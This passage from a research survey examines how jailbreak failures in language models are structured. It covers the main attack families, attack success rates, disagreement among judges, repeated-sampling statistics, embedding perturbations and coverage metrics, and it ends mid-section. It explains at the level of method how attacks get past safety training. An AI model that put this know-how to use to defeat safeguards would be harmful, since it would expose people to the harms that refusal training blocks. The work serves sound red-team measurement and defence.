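# The structure of safety failure regions in language models under adversarial attack

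## Background: safety training, attacks and failure regions

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that release these models train them to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons and similar harms. The models refuse most such requests when they are worded plainly, but some rewordings still get an answer. Researchers call these rewordings jailbreaks, and have collected and classified many of them since 2023.

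It is much less clear whether the prompts that work are isolated accidents or parts of larger regions in which nearly any prompt would work. This matters for repair because a developer can train away isolated accidents one by one, but if the prompts belong to a region, others in it will still work after the known ones are fixed.

### How safety fine-tuning produces refusals

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes what usually follows. Developers train the model on sample replies written by crowdworkers, then use people's comparisons of candidate replies to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model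 learns to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

Models learn to refuse from many comparisons in the preference data, where the preferred reply to a harmful request is a refusal. Some newer models also learn to reason about whether a request is safe before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Safety fine-tuning means any training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

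Safety training leaves the model's underlying knowledge largely in place. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that it only shifts probability among behaviours the model already had, so the model can still write a harmful answer, but with low probability. They take this idea from studies of how models learn to reason, so its application to safety is an analogy. Still, a jailbreak could hardly draw out a detailed harmful answer if the training had erased the ability to write one.

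### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Most later work builds on the definition of a successful attack in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). An attacker starts with a request P that the model has learned to refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P and fails if the model refuses. A third label, "unclear", covers other replies that don't address P, such as when the model cannot interpret P′. Wei and colleagues did not grade the answers for correctness.

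Someone or something has to decide which replies count, and in large studies this is usually another model, the judge. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, define the judge as a function that takes the reply and the original request and returns true or false. They leave the disguised prompt out because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is then a plain average. With S = 1 for a success and S = 0 for a failure over N attempts,

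ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

Two attacks can each score 50% on average by breaking the same half of the requests or opposite halves. The shape of the failures depends on this overlap, which cannot be determined from the averages.

Jailbreaks remain a problem, but the effort they take varies widely by model and topic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records vulnerabilities in every system tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. By May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same team needed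 about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported the cost of finding universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). One for Grok 4.5 cost $58 to find. FAR.AI's testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that a search would cost an attacker more than $14,000. These figures are for whole products, which have input filters, output filters and monitors around the model, so they are weak evidence about refusal training alone. Still, universal jailbreaks suggest that failures within a domain are related, because the same attack works on most of them.

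### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built on one idea. Six come up again and again:

- Role-play and persona attacks ask the model to speak as a character, or address it in the voice of one, for whom the usual rules supposedly do not hold.
- Persuasion attacks give the request a respectable reason, such as research or professional duty.
- Encoding and translation attacks put the request into a cipher, a computer encoding or a language that is rare in safety data.
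- Optimised suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that a search algorithm tunes until a refusal becomes unlikely. The search typically uses the model's gradients or output probabilities.
- In attacks refined by another model, a second language model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation that begins innocently and moves towards the harmful goal by degrees.

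Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table below shows attack success rates, in per cent, for one attack from each of several families, with encoding and translation on separate rows.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.5 | 60.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
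| CipherChat (encoding) | 9.5 | 68.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| Multijail (translation) | 68.5 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| LLM-Adaptive (optimised text) | 95.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| PAIR (refined by another model) | 67.5 | 79.5 | 37.0 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 70.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 53.0 | 35.5 |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 23.2 |

The two models on the right are much safer on average, but the improvement varies widely by attack. The success rate of optimised text fell from above 90% to almost zero, while the multi-turn attack still worked on about half the requests put to o1-mini. The cipher attack worked far better against Claude 3.7 Sonnet than against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model. If failures formed a single region that shrank with better training, the success rates of all the attacks should fall roughly together.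 The uneven results hint that failures don't form such a region, but they are only a hint because one attack is a small sample of a family.

### Two proposed causes

The idea that failures have structure comes largely from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

Safety training can fail because of competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing means breaking an instruction or writing an improbable continuation. Safety training can also fail because of mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

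To test the proposal, they built attacks from each principle and ran 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests from the developers' safety testing. They labelled the replies by hand. For competing objectives, they compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the feature thought to make them work. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25%, while the inverted instructions worked on none. These differences amount to only five and eight requests out of 32, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

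The evidence for mismatched generalisation is clearer, because models became more vulnerable to requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, as they became able to read it. These requests succeeded on 34% of attempts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, but only 3% with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, 91% were "unclear" because it could not read the encoding.

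Combinations of attacks worked best, and the strongest succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Three of the four popular role-play prompts tested failed on it every time and the fourth worked on 9% of requests, whereas three of the four worked on at least half of the requests to GPT-4. This training did not protect Claude v1.3 from several other methods, including the Base64 attack and the combinations, and the best combination succeeded on 84% of requests.

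Both causes depend on general properties of prompts, so they imply that failures have structure. If mismatched generalisation is real, failures should occur wherever the form of the input lies outside the safety data, whatever the topic. Peláez-González and colleagues make this structure explicit by describing the causes as regions of training data. Competing objectives occupy the overlap between helpful and harmful examples, and mismatched generalisation occupies the pretraining text that the preference data never reached. They add a third cause, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful region where examples are too sparse to hold up against small changes. This picture is helpful but conceptual, as they did not measure where any of these regions lie in an actual model.

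Wei and colleagues also could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Shida and colleagues later combined three techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. An educational framing alone succeeded in one of seven harm categories. Adding a demand that the model assess its own answer raised the count to five, and adding an expert persona as well left it at five. They interpret this as mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training had covered the techniques singly but not together. But they report only one of the three techniques on its own, educational framing, which they themselves give as an example of competing objectives. The result shows that combining techniques helps, as it did in 2023, but does not show which cause is responsible.

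### The failure set

To ask about the shape of failures one first needs a definition of the whole collection. Let f(p) be a harm score for the model's reply to prompt p, and choose a threshold τ. The failure set is

F_τ = { p : f(p) > τ }.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of input filters, uses this division and also names the safe set, where f(p) < τ, and the boundary, where f(p) = τ. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the main attempt to map a failure region, uses a score from 0 to 1 called Alignment Deviation (AD). Judge models rate each reply in ten harm categories, such as violence, fraud and malware, and AD is the highest of the ten ratings. The paper sets the threshold at 0.5.

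Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can fall on either side of τ in different runs, and a different judge would produce a different F_τ. The definition also covers only one kind of error. It leaves out mistaken refusals, such as refusing to discuss Harry Potter's criminal history, an example from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

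Membership in a failure region can also vary a good deal among prompts that one attack writes for the same question. Xu and colleagues had each attack write ten prompts per question and reported the spread of the outcomes. For ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside an innocuous task, the standard deviation was 0.49 on several questions, which for ten yes-or-no results means four or six successes. So an attack can have a high ASR even if many of its prompts for some questions fail. Whether the successful and failed prompts count as neighbours depends on how closeness is defined.

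### Why a region needs a space and a distance

A failure region is a connected or densely filled part of the failure set, so defining one requires a measure of distance between prompts. Prompts are discrete strings, so no continuous path joins one to another, and without an added notion of distance each is an isolated point. Counting edits gives a distance, but it suits this purpose poorly because it doesn't track meaning. Deleting a "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a translation requires many edits and largely preserves it.

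Researchers therefore place prompts in some other space before they draw anything. Three are in common use:

- In a space of scored features, a model rates each prompt on a few chosen properties. Munshi and colleagues use two, each from 0 to 1: how indirect the request is, and how much authority the speaker claims.
- In a space of sentence embeddings, a separate network turns each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
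- In activation space, the coordinates are the numbers that the target model itself computes at a given layer while it processes the prompt.

The question "How do I bake a heart-shaped cake?" and the demand "As head pastry chef to the royal household, I require the method for a heart-shaped cake" mean nearly the same thing, so a sentence encoder would put them close together. But they are far apart on the grid of indirection and authority, because the first speaker claims no authority and the second claims a lot. Changing "heart" to "bomb" in the plain question leaves its position on the grid unchanged, but may well move it in activation space towards requests that the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues give a bomb-shaped cake as their example of a harmless question that jailbreak detectors are liable to flag.

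Each space distorts failure regions in its own way. A grid with two features puts a huge number of prompts in each cell, some of which succeed as attacks and some of which fail, so one prompt's score has to represent the whole cell. Grid maps keep the most successful attack, which makes the regions look fuller than they are. In activation space, a prompt's position relative to harmful and harmless requests can change with the layer. Zhang and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts that start near plainly harmful requests and move close to harmless ones in later layers.

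Failure regions are easier to study in image classifiers because an image is already a list of numbers, so distances between images can be measured directly. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They later showed that these changes fill whole subspaces of many dimensions, parts of which separately trained classifiers share. The parallel with jailbreaks is also loose because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an altered image causes an error, whereas a jailbreak draws out something the model is able to do, often with a readable wrapper that works for many different requests.

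### Three rival pictures

Three pictures of the failure set are in play, and they make different predictions.

If failures are scattered points, small changes to a working prompt should usually break it, and prompts near a successful one should succeed no more often than prompts chosen at random. Training on known jailbreaks would then prevent those jailbreaks but few others.

If each family of attacks has its own failure region, prompts close to a successful one should tend to succeed too, but a path from one family to another would pass through prompts that the model refuses. Developers could then close the regions one at a time. Claude v1.3 is consistent with this account, since it resisted role-play attacks but often failed against Base64 and combined attacks.

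In the last picture, many kinds of attack lead into a single failure region. Role-play and cipher prompts look very different, but both would put the model in the same internal state, in which the request no longer triggers a refusal. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causal research on model security, cites work of this kind, in which successful jailbreaks move a prompt's internal representation along a common "acceptance direction". A defence that acted on this shared state could stop families of attack that nobody had trained against.

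More than one description of a model's failure regions can be correct, because each may apply to a different space. For instance, Xu and colleagues found that attacks form separate clusters in an early layer but share one region in a deep layer.

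## What fixes the edge of a failure region

All three pictures assume that we can tell whether a prompt belongs to the failure set. Near the edge of the set, the answer depends on which judge evaluates the reply, how many replies the tester samples, and small differences in wording. These effects are large enough that two careful teams could map the same model and find quite different regions.

### The judge

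Judges give different results partly because they measure different things. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, comes with a classifier that checks whether a reply shows the requested harmful behaviour. StrongReject screens out refusals and rates how specific and convincing the remaining replies are. JADES breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. JailbreakBench uses a language model to give a single verdict.

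Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested these four judges and two others on replies that people had already labelled. One set had 400 replies from four older models under five attacks. The other had 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and was harder because it excluded refusals. Five of the judges use a general language model to read the replies. Mu used the same model for all five, so differences among them come from the method of judging.

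JADES matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject matched them on 89.5% and 93.0%, and the JailbreakBench judge on 85.5% of the second set. Each set comes from a team that also built one of the judges, which may favour that judge, but JADES also led on the other team's set.

A judge can get the attack success rate nearly right and still misplace the edge of a failure region. In the second set, people counted 73 of the 330 replies as successful jailbreaks, or 22.1%. Mu's percentages imply that JADES counted about 77 (23.3%) and the JailbreakBench judge about 85 (25.8%). The JailbreakBench judge wrongly accepted about 30 replies and wrongly rejected about 18. These errors largely cancel in the success rate, but each one puts a prompt on the wrong side of the edge.

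Judges can diverge much further when harmful replies are rare. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran two judges over the same replies from a small open model. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and HarmBench's classifier 0.3%, a fifteenfold difference. In a blind human audit of 500 replies, only 14% of those Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. The audit also found harm in about 3% of the replies that both judges had passed, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. Since both judges passed well over 90% of replies, they may have missed more harmful replies than either caught.

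The edge also depends on the threshold for counting a reply as a success. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts from five attack families to seven open models and scored every reply in three ways. A language model, Phi-4, labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main measure counts harmful and partly harmful replies as successes, and a stricter one counts only harmful replies. The third measure counts a reply as a success unless it is shorter than 50 characters or contains a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

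| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models under the simple rule, the second safest under the main measure, and the safest under the strict one, even though all three columns describe the same replies. Much of the discrepancy arises because the rule's list of refusal phrases used only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least 49 such refusals. If these were counted as refusals, its attack success rate under the rule would fall from 40.8% to about 21%.

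The first two columns share a judge and differ only in the threshold. The choice of threshold matters most for requests disguised by ciphers, odd spellings or other languages. Across all seven models, 62.3% of these prompts drew a reply that Phi-4 rated at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% drew one it rated outright harmful. A map of failures would show a broad region here at the lower threshold but only a few small spots at the higher one.

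The levels are provisional because Niloy and Rahaman have not validated the Phi-4 judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Phi-4 also graded its own replies, since it is one of the seven models. But the ranking depends on the measure, regardless of which column is most accurate.

### Chance

Even when the judge and threshold are fixed, a model's choice of tokens can still be random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

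In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this randomness changes the outcome. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 plainly worded harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The label changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests at temperature 1, and for 5% to 12% at temperature 0, where replies should not vary. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to an inconsistent judge, which alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5 7B. The count also depended on which judge was used. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests received more than one label under one judge and 27% under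 another.

None of these requests used a jailbreak, so ordinary harmful requests can also lie on the edge of the failure set. The edge is most blurred where people disagree about harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Membership in the failure set is therefore a matter of probability. Let p now stand for the chance that a single reply to a given prompt is harmful. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

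chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single test would almost certainly record such a prompt as safe, but an attacker who can try it a hundred times will probably succeed.

The failure set grows with the number of tries. Suppose a prompt belongs to the set when n tries are more likely than not to produce at least one harmful reply. With a single try, only prompts with p above 50% belong. The threshold falls to 6.7% with ten tries, 0.7% with a hundred, and 0.07% with a thousand.

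#### Why averages grow more slowly

Published success rates are averages over many requests, and they rise much more slowly with repeated tries than the formula suggests. If half of the requests have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%, then after 100 tries almost all of the first half have succeeded but fewer than one in ten of the second, so the average is 55%. If every request had the mean p of 5.05%, the average would be above 99%. Even after 1,000 tries, the mixed set reaches only 82%.

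In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case. Their data came from best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many random variations of a request until one works. The tests covered 159 requests and several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. On each request, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, the gap after n tries shrank only as a power law, roughly n⁻ᵇ, so each tenfold increase in tries cut it by the same factor.

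They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when there are enough requests with p close to zero, meaning that the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. The chance that any one request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of tries, but for some requests p is so small that this chance has barely fallen, and those requests determine the average. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed tries, so it had no such tail of hard requests and its average rose faster.

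Because the tail governs the growth, one can estimate the later success rate from a modest test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies among requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how thickly requests crowd near zero. If ASRₙ is the success rate after n tries, their estimate for a larger number N is

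ASR_N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASRₙ)(n/N)^α.

For example, if 100 tries break 80% of requests and α = 0.4, the formula predicts that 1,000 tries will break 92%. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions from 100 tries missed the true rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. A naive method that inserts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ missed by 12 points because it treats any request that survived 100 tries as unbreakable.

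Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization were at first less successful than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth try the random changes were more successful, and after 1,000 tries their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

#### A dispute about the growth law

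It is less clear how success rates grow at very large numbers of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the law itself. They write the average chance that all k replies are safe as approximately

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

where e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe reply that any request approaches. Without an attack, some requests are almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero and only the slow power law remains. An attack that adds optimised text can leave even the safest request with some fixed chance of failure. Then μ is positive, and the exponential factor takes over. Halder and colleagues observed the fast regime in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. If they are right, a strong enough attack moves every request into the failure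 set of a weak model, given enough tries.

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the interpretation of the exponential turn. A benchmark has a finite number of requests, so its average is a finite sum of exponentials, and the curve must turn exponential for any model once only the hardest request remains. To test this, Biroli sent 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models. The exponent never settled, rising from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. For the smaller model, the curve turned exponential after about 100 tries under Granite's labels, but still had not after 10,000 under HarmBench's. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the turn came later for larger subsets, as expected if it is an artefact of the benchmark's finite size.

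This objection is convincing for random variations, and the arithmetic behind it applies to any finite benchmark. But Biroli did not test optimised attacks, for which Halder and colleagues saw the exponential regime, so some attack may still give every request a minimum risk. A larger benchmark with harder requests could distinguish the two explanations, because the turn would move further out as the benchmark grew if it were an artefact, but stay in place if the minimum risk were real.

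#### How many samples are enough

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, drew up to five replies per prompt. The measured success rate rose each time they increased the number of replies, mostly in the first few increases. They recommend about three replies as a compromise between computation and coverage. The evidence for that number is weak because the models were very small, simple heuristics judged the replies, and one model, Gemma, produced only four successes with three replies per prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure on each reply, three replies would reveal the failure about 3% of the time.

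Larsen recommends sampling anywhere from one reply at temperature zero to ten when pooling temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the label from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, and ten replies raised the agreement above 97%. This is good advice for finding out what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one success, so a map of failures under attack has to record the rare outcomes that a majority label hides.

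Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to hit, and for these the alternative is to forecast. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider many different queries instead of many tries at one. For each query they estimate the chance of a harmful output, which can be above zero even if every reply so far was a refusal. They then ask how large the highest of these chances will be in a bigger batch. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, they find that

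−log Q(n) ≈ A · n^(−B),

and they fit A and B to the ten highest values in a small test. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in ten thousand for n = 1,000. The rule then predicts about 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000. A test of a thousand queries would probably find nothing, although a deployment a hundred times larger would contain a query that fails once in sixty tries.

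Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, as an easier-to-measure stand-in for harmful answers in general. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker with a new idea. Even so, many apparently failed attacks had a small but real chance of success, so a map that colours all refused prompts alike doesn't show how close each one is to failing.

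### Wording

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone and varies the reply. Changing the prompt can alter p itself. Most best-of-N experiments mix the two, because each try uses a new variation and draws a new reply. Biroli separated them by collecting 300 replies to each of 100 variations of every request, and described the results with

p = e^(−α − η/T).

Here α is the resistance shared by all variations of the request, η is the extra resistance of one variation, and T is the temperature. This α is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' α.

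The fitted values differ sharply between models. For a typical request to Gemma 2 9B, they imply about a 5% chance that Granite flags a reply to the median variation, and at most a 7% chance for the variation most likely to be flagged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures are about 0.4% and 63%. The choice of variation therefore hardly matters for Gemma, but it can turn a near-certain refusal into a likely failure for Llama. These figures are rough because the variations were random noise in the model's numerical representation of the prompt, Biroli tuned the amount of noise separately for each model, and Granite flags many harmless replies.

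A variation's effect is largely determined before the model writes anything. A linear readout of the activations at the end of the altered prompt explained 69% of the differences in success rate among variations of the same request.

#### Flip rates in JailBound

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for places where a small change to the input is especially likely to change the outcome. They scored token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The score rises as the model becomes more likely to begin an agreeable reply and less likely to begin a refusal. They measured sensitivity by the size of the score's gradient, which is how steeply the score changes when the embeddings change slightly.

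The researchers collected two groups of points with high scores: "high-value" points, which have a small gradient, and "safety-sensitivity" points, which have a large one. They then moved the points by eight distances in four fixed directions, kept the moves that preserved the meaning, and counted how often the judge's verdict on the reply changed. The target model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives these flip rates in per cent for JailBound's own prompts and for prompts from an earlier benchmark, S-Eval.

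| Distance moved | Sensitive, JailBound | Sensitive, S-Eval | High-value, JailBound | High-value, S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 21.4 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.10 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.40 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.80 | 25.0 | 32.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 1.60 | 29.6 | 36.7 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 3.20 | 34.0 | 41.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 6.40 | 39.3 | 46.4 | 12.5 | 16.1 |

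The sensitive points flip more often than the high-value points at every distance, and their flip rate rises steadily with distance. The high-value points show no clear trend, although the largest move is 128 times the smallest. But the sample is small. Most of the percentages are consistent with about 56 moves per cell, so one flip changes a rate by nearly two percentage points. For JailBound's own prompts, the two groups differ by two to five flips at each of the four shortest distances.

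Wu and colleagues treat the gradient only as a signal of local sensitivity and warn that it does not establish closeness to a safety boundary. A score can change steeply without any change of verdict nearby, and it can be flat close to an edge. Sensitive points may therefore lie far from the edge of a failure region, and high-value points may lie close to it.

The high flip rates of the sensitive points are direct evidence that verdicts change nearby, but the low rates of the high-value points are harder to interpret. In a companion test, only about half of the high-value points from these two sources drew a harmful reply. Because the flip rate counts changes in both directions, it may be low partly because the model kept refusing at some of these points. The experiment also did not measure the flip rate at distance zero. Larsen's results suggest that a few verdicts would have changed without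 any move, even though the target ran at temperature zero.

These points also can't be typed as prompts, so Wu and colleagues had to convert them into text. The conversion alone lowered the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%. In some cases, the nearest usable text evidently fell outside the failure set.

#### Small edits that break and make jailbreaks

Earlier work on optimised suffixes pointed to a much more fragile kind of failure, in which changing a few characters of the suffix often stopped it from working. SmoothLLM, a defence published in 2023, exploits this fragility. According to Mu's summary, it perturbs the prompt and then aggregates the model's outputs. We would expect such fragility if failures were scattered points.

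However, later results show that small random edits can also produce failures. Feng and colleagues tested one attack that only changes letters and capitalization at random. Within 1,000 tries, it succeeded on 88% to 98% of the requests, depending on the judge and on whether the target was GPT-4.1-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that success is due to chance, because each try also sampled a new reply. But Biroli found the same two-part pattern with character edits as with numerical noise, so the wording also contributes.

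The two findings are compatible. A suffix search may end at an unusual string with few neighbours that also work, in which case a random edit will nearly always break it. Most neighbours of a plain request are safe, but an attacker who tries a thousand of them needs only one unsafe one. The edge, measured in character edits, would then be ragged, with small patches of failure among prompts that the model normally refuses.

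Suffixes may also be brittle because of how researchers searched for them. A search that rewards only success does not favour jailbreaks that survive editing. Wu and colleagues' high-value search also penalised steepness, and the verdict changed less often at the points it found than at the sensitive ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because moving an embedding differs from changing a character, and nobody has yet applied the same edits to the results of both kinds of search.

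### What a map has to report

A map of failures needs to state its judge, its threshold, the number of replies per prompt and the size of the perturbation. The first three define the set. Let p(x) be the chance that the chosen judge scores a reply to prompt x above the threshold τ, at a stated temperature. With n replies, one workable definition is

F = { x : 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ > ½ }.

The cut-off of one half is a convention, and a cautious developer might choose a lower one. Whether a member of F belongs to a region or stands alone depends on how many of the prompts within a given distance are also in F, so the size of the perturbation matters. The distance needs a unit, since a move of 0.4 in JailBound's embeddings has no fixed equivalent in changed letters or in steps on a grid of prompt features.

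A fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 that Munshi and colleagues set for Alignment Deviation, only partly determines the edge of a failure region, which also depends on the number of tries and how replies are labeled. In Biroli's experiments, when Granite labeled the replies, about 100 tries were enough to put all 400 requests in the failure set of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests to the Qwen models never produced a harmful reply, even after 10,000 tries.

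## How much of the failure set an attack or test suite reaches

Nobody can list every prompt that breaks a model, so researchers can't directly measure what share of the failure set a test has found. Instead, they use narrower measures. They count the requests on a fixed list for which at least one version of an attack succeeds, or they measure how much of a chosen part of the model's activation space the test prompts reach. The measured coverage depends a good deal on which list or part of the space the tester chooses.

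### What a single success rate leaves out

Success rates do not show how much the successes of different versions of an attack overlap, so they only loosely limit the share of requests that at least one version breaks. If three versions succeed on 20%, 30% and 40% of the requests, that share could be as low as 40%, if the strongest version breaks every request the others break, or as high as 90%, if no two versions break the same request. Calculating the exact share requires a record of which version broke which request, which papers rarely publish.

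Most attacks have settings that the attacker chooses, such as the template, number of rounds, cipher or length, and the choice can greatly change how often the attack succeeds. CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude 2 with one programming language and 74% with another (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*). Yet papers often present a new attack at its best setting and compare it with one setting of each older attack.

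A benchmark's reported success rate may also reflect one configuration of an attack rather than the whole family, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tried several configurations of each attack on three development models and kept those with the highest success rates.

### Union Coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two numbers to publish alongside the success rate. Let P be the set of requests and S(v) the requests that configuration v breaks. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

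UC = |S(v₁) ∪ S(v₂) ∪ … ∪ S(v_m)| / |P|.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

If every configuration works equally well, VSM is 0. If the best one succeeds on 80% of requests and the average is 20%, VSM is 0.75, and the published figure is a poor guide to how the attack usually performs.

#### Three templates for one attack

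Their first case study used PAIR, in which a second model refines the prompt. PAIR comes with three templates, which tell that model to rely on role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds on 100 HarmBench requests, giving nine configurations, and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. The targets were Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The table shows the percentage of requests broken. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the union expected if the three templates succeeded independently.

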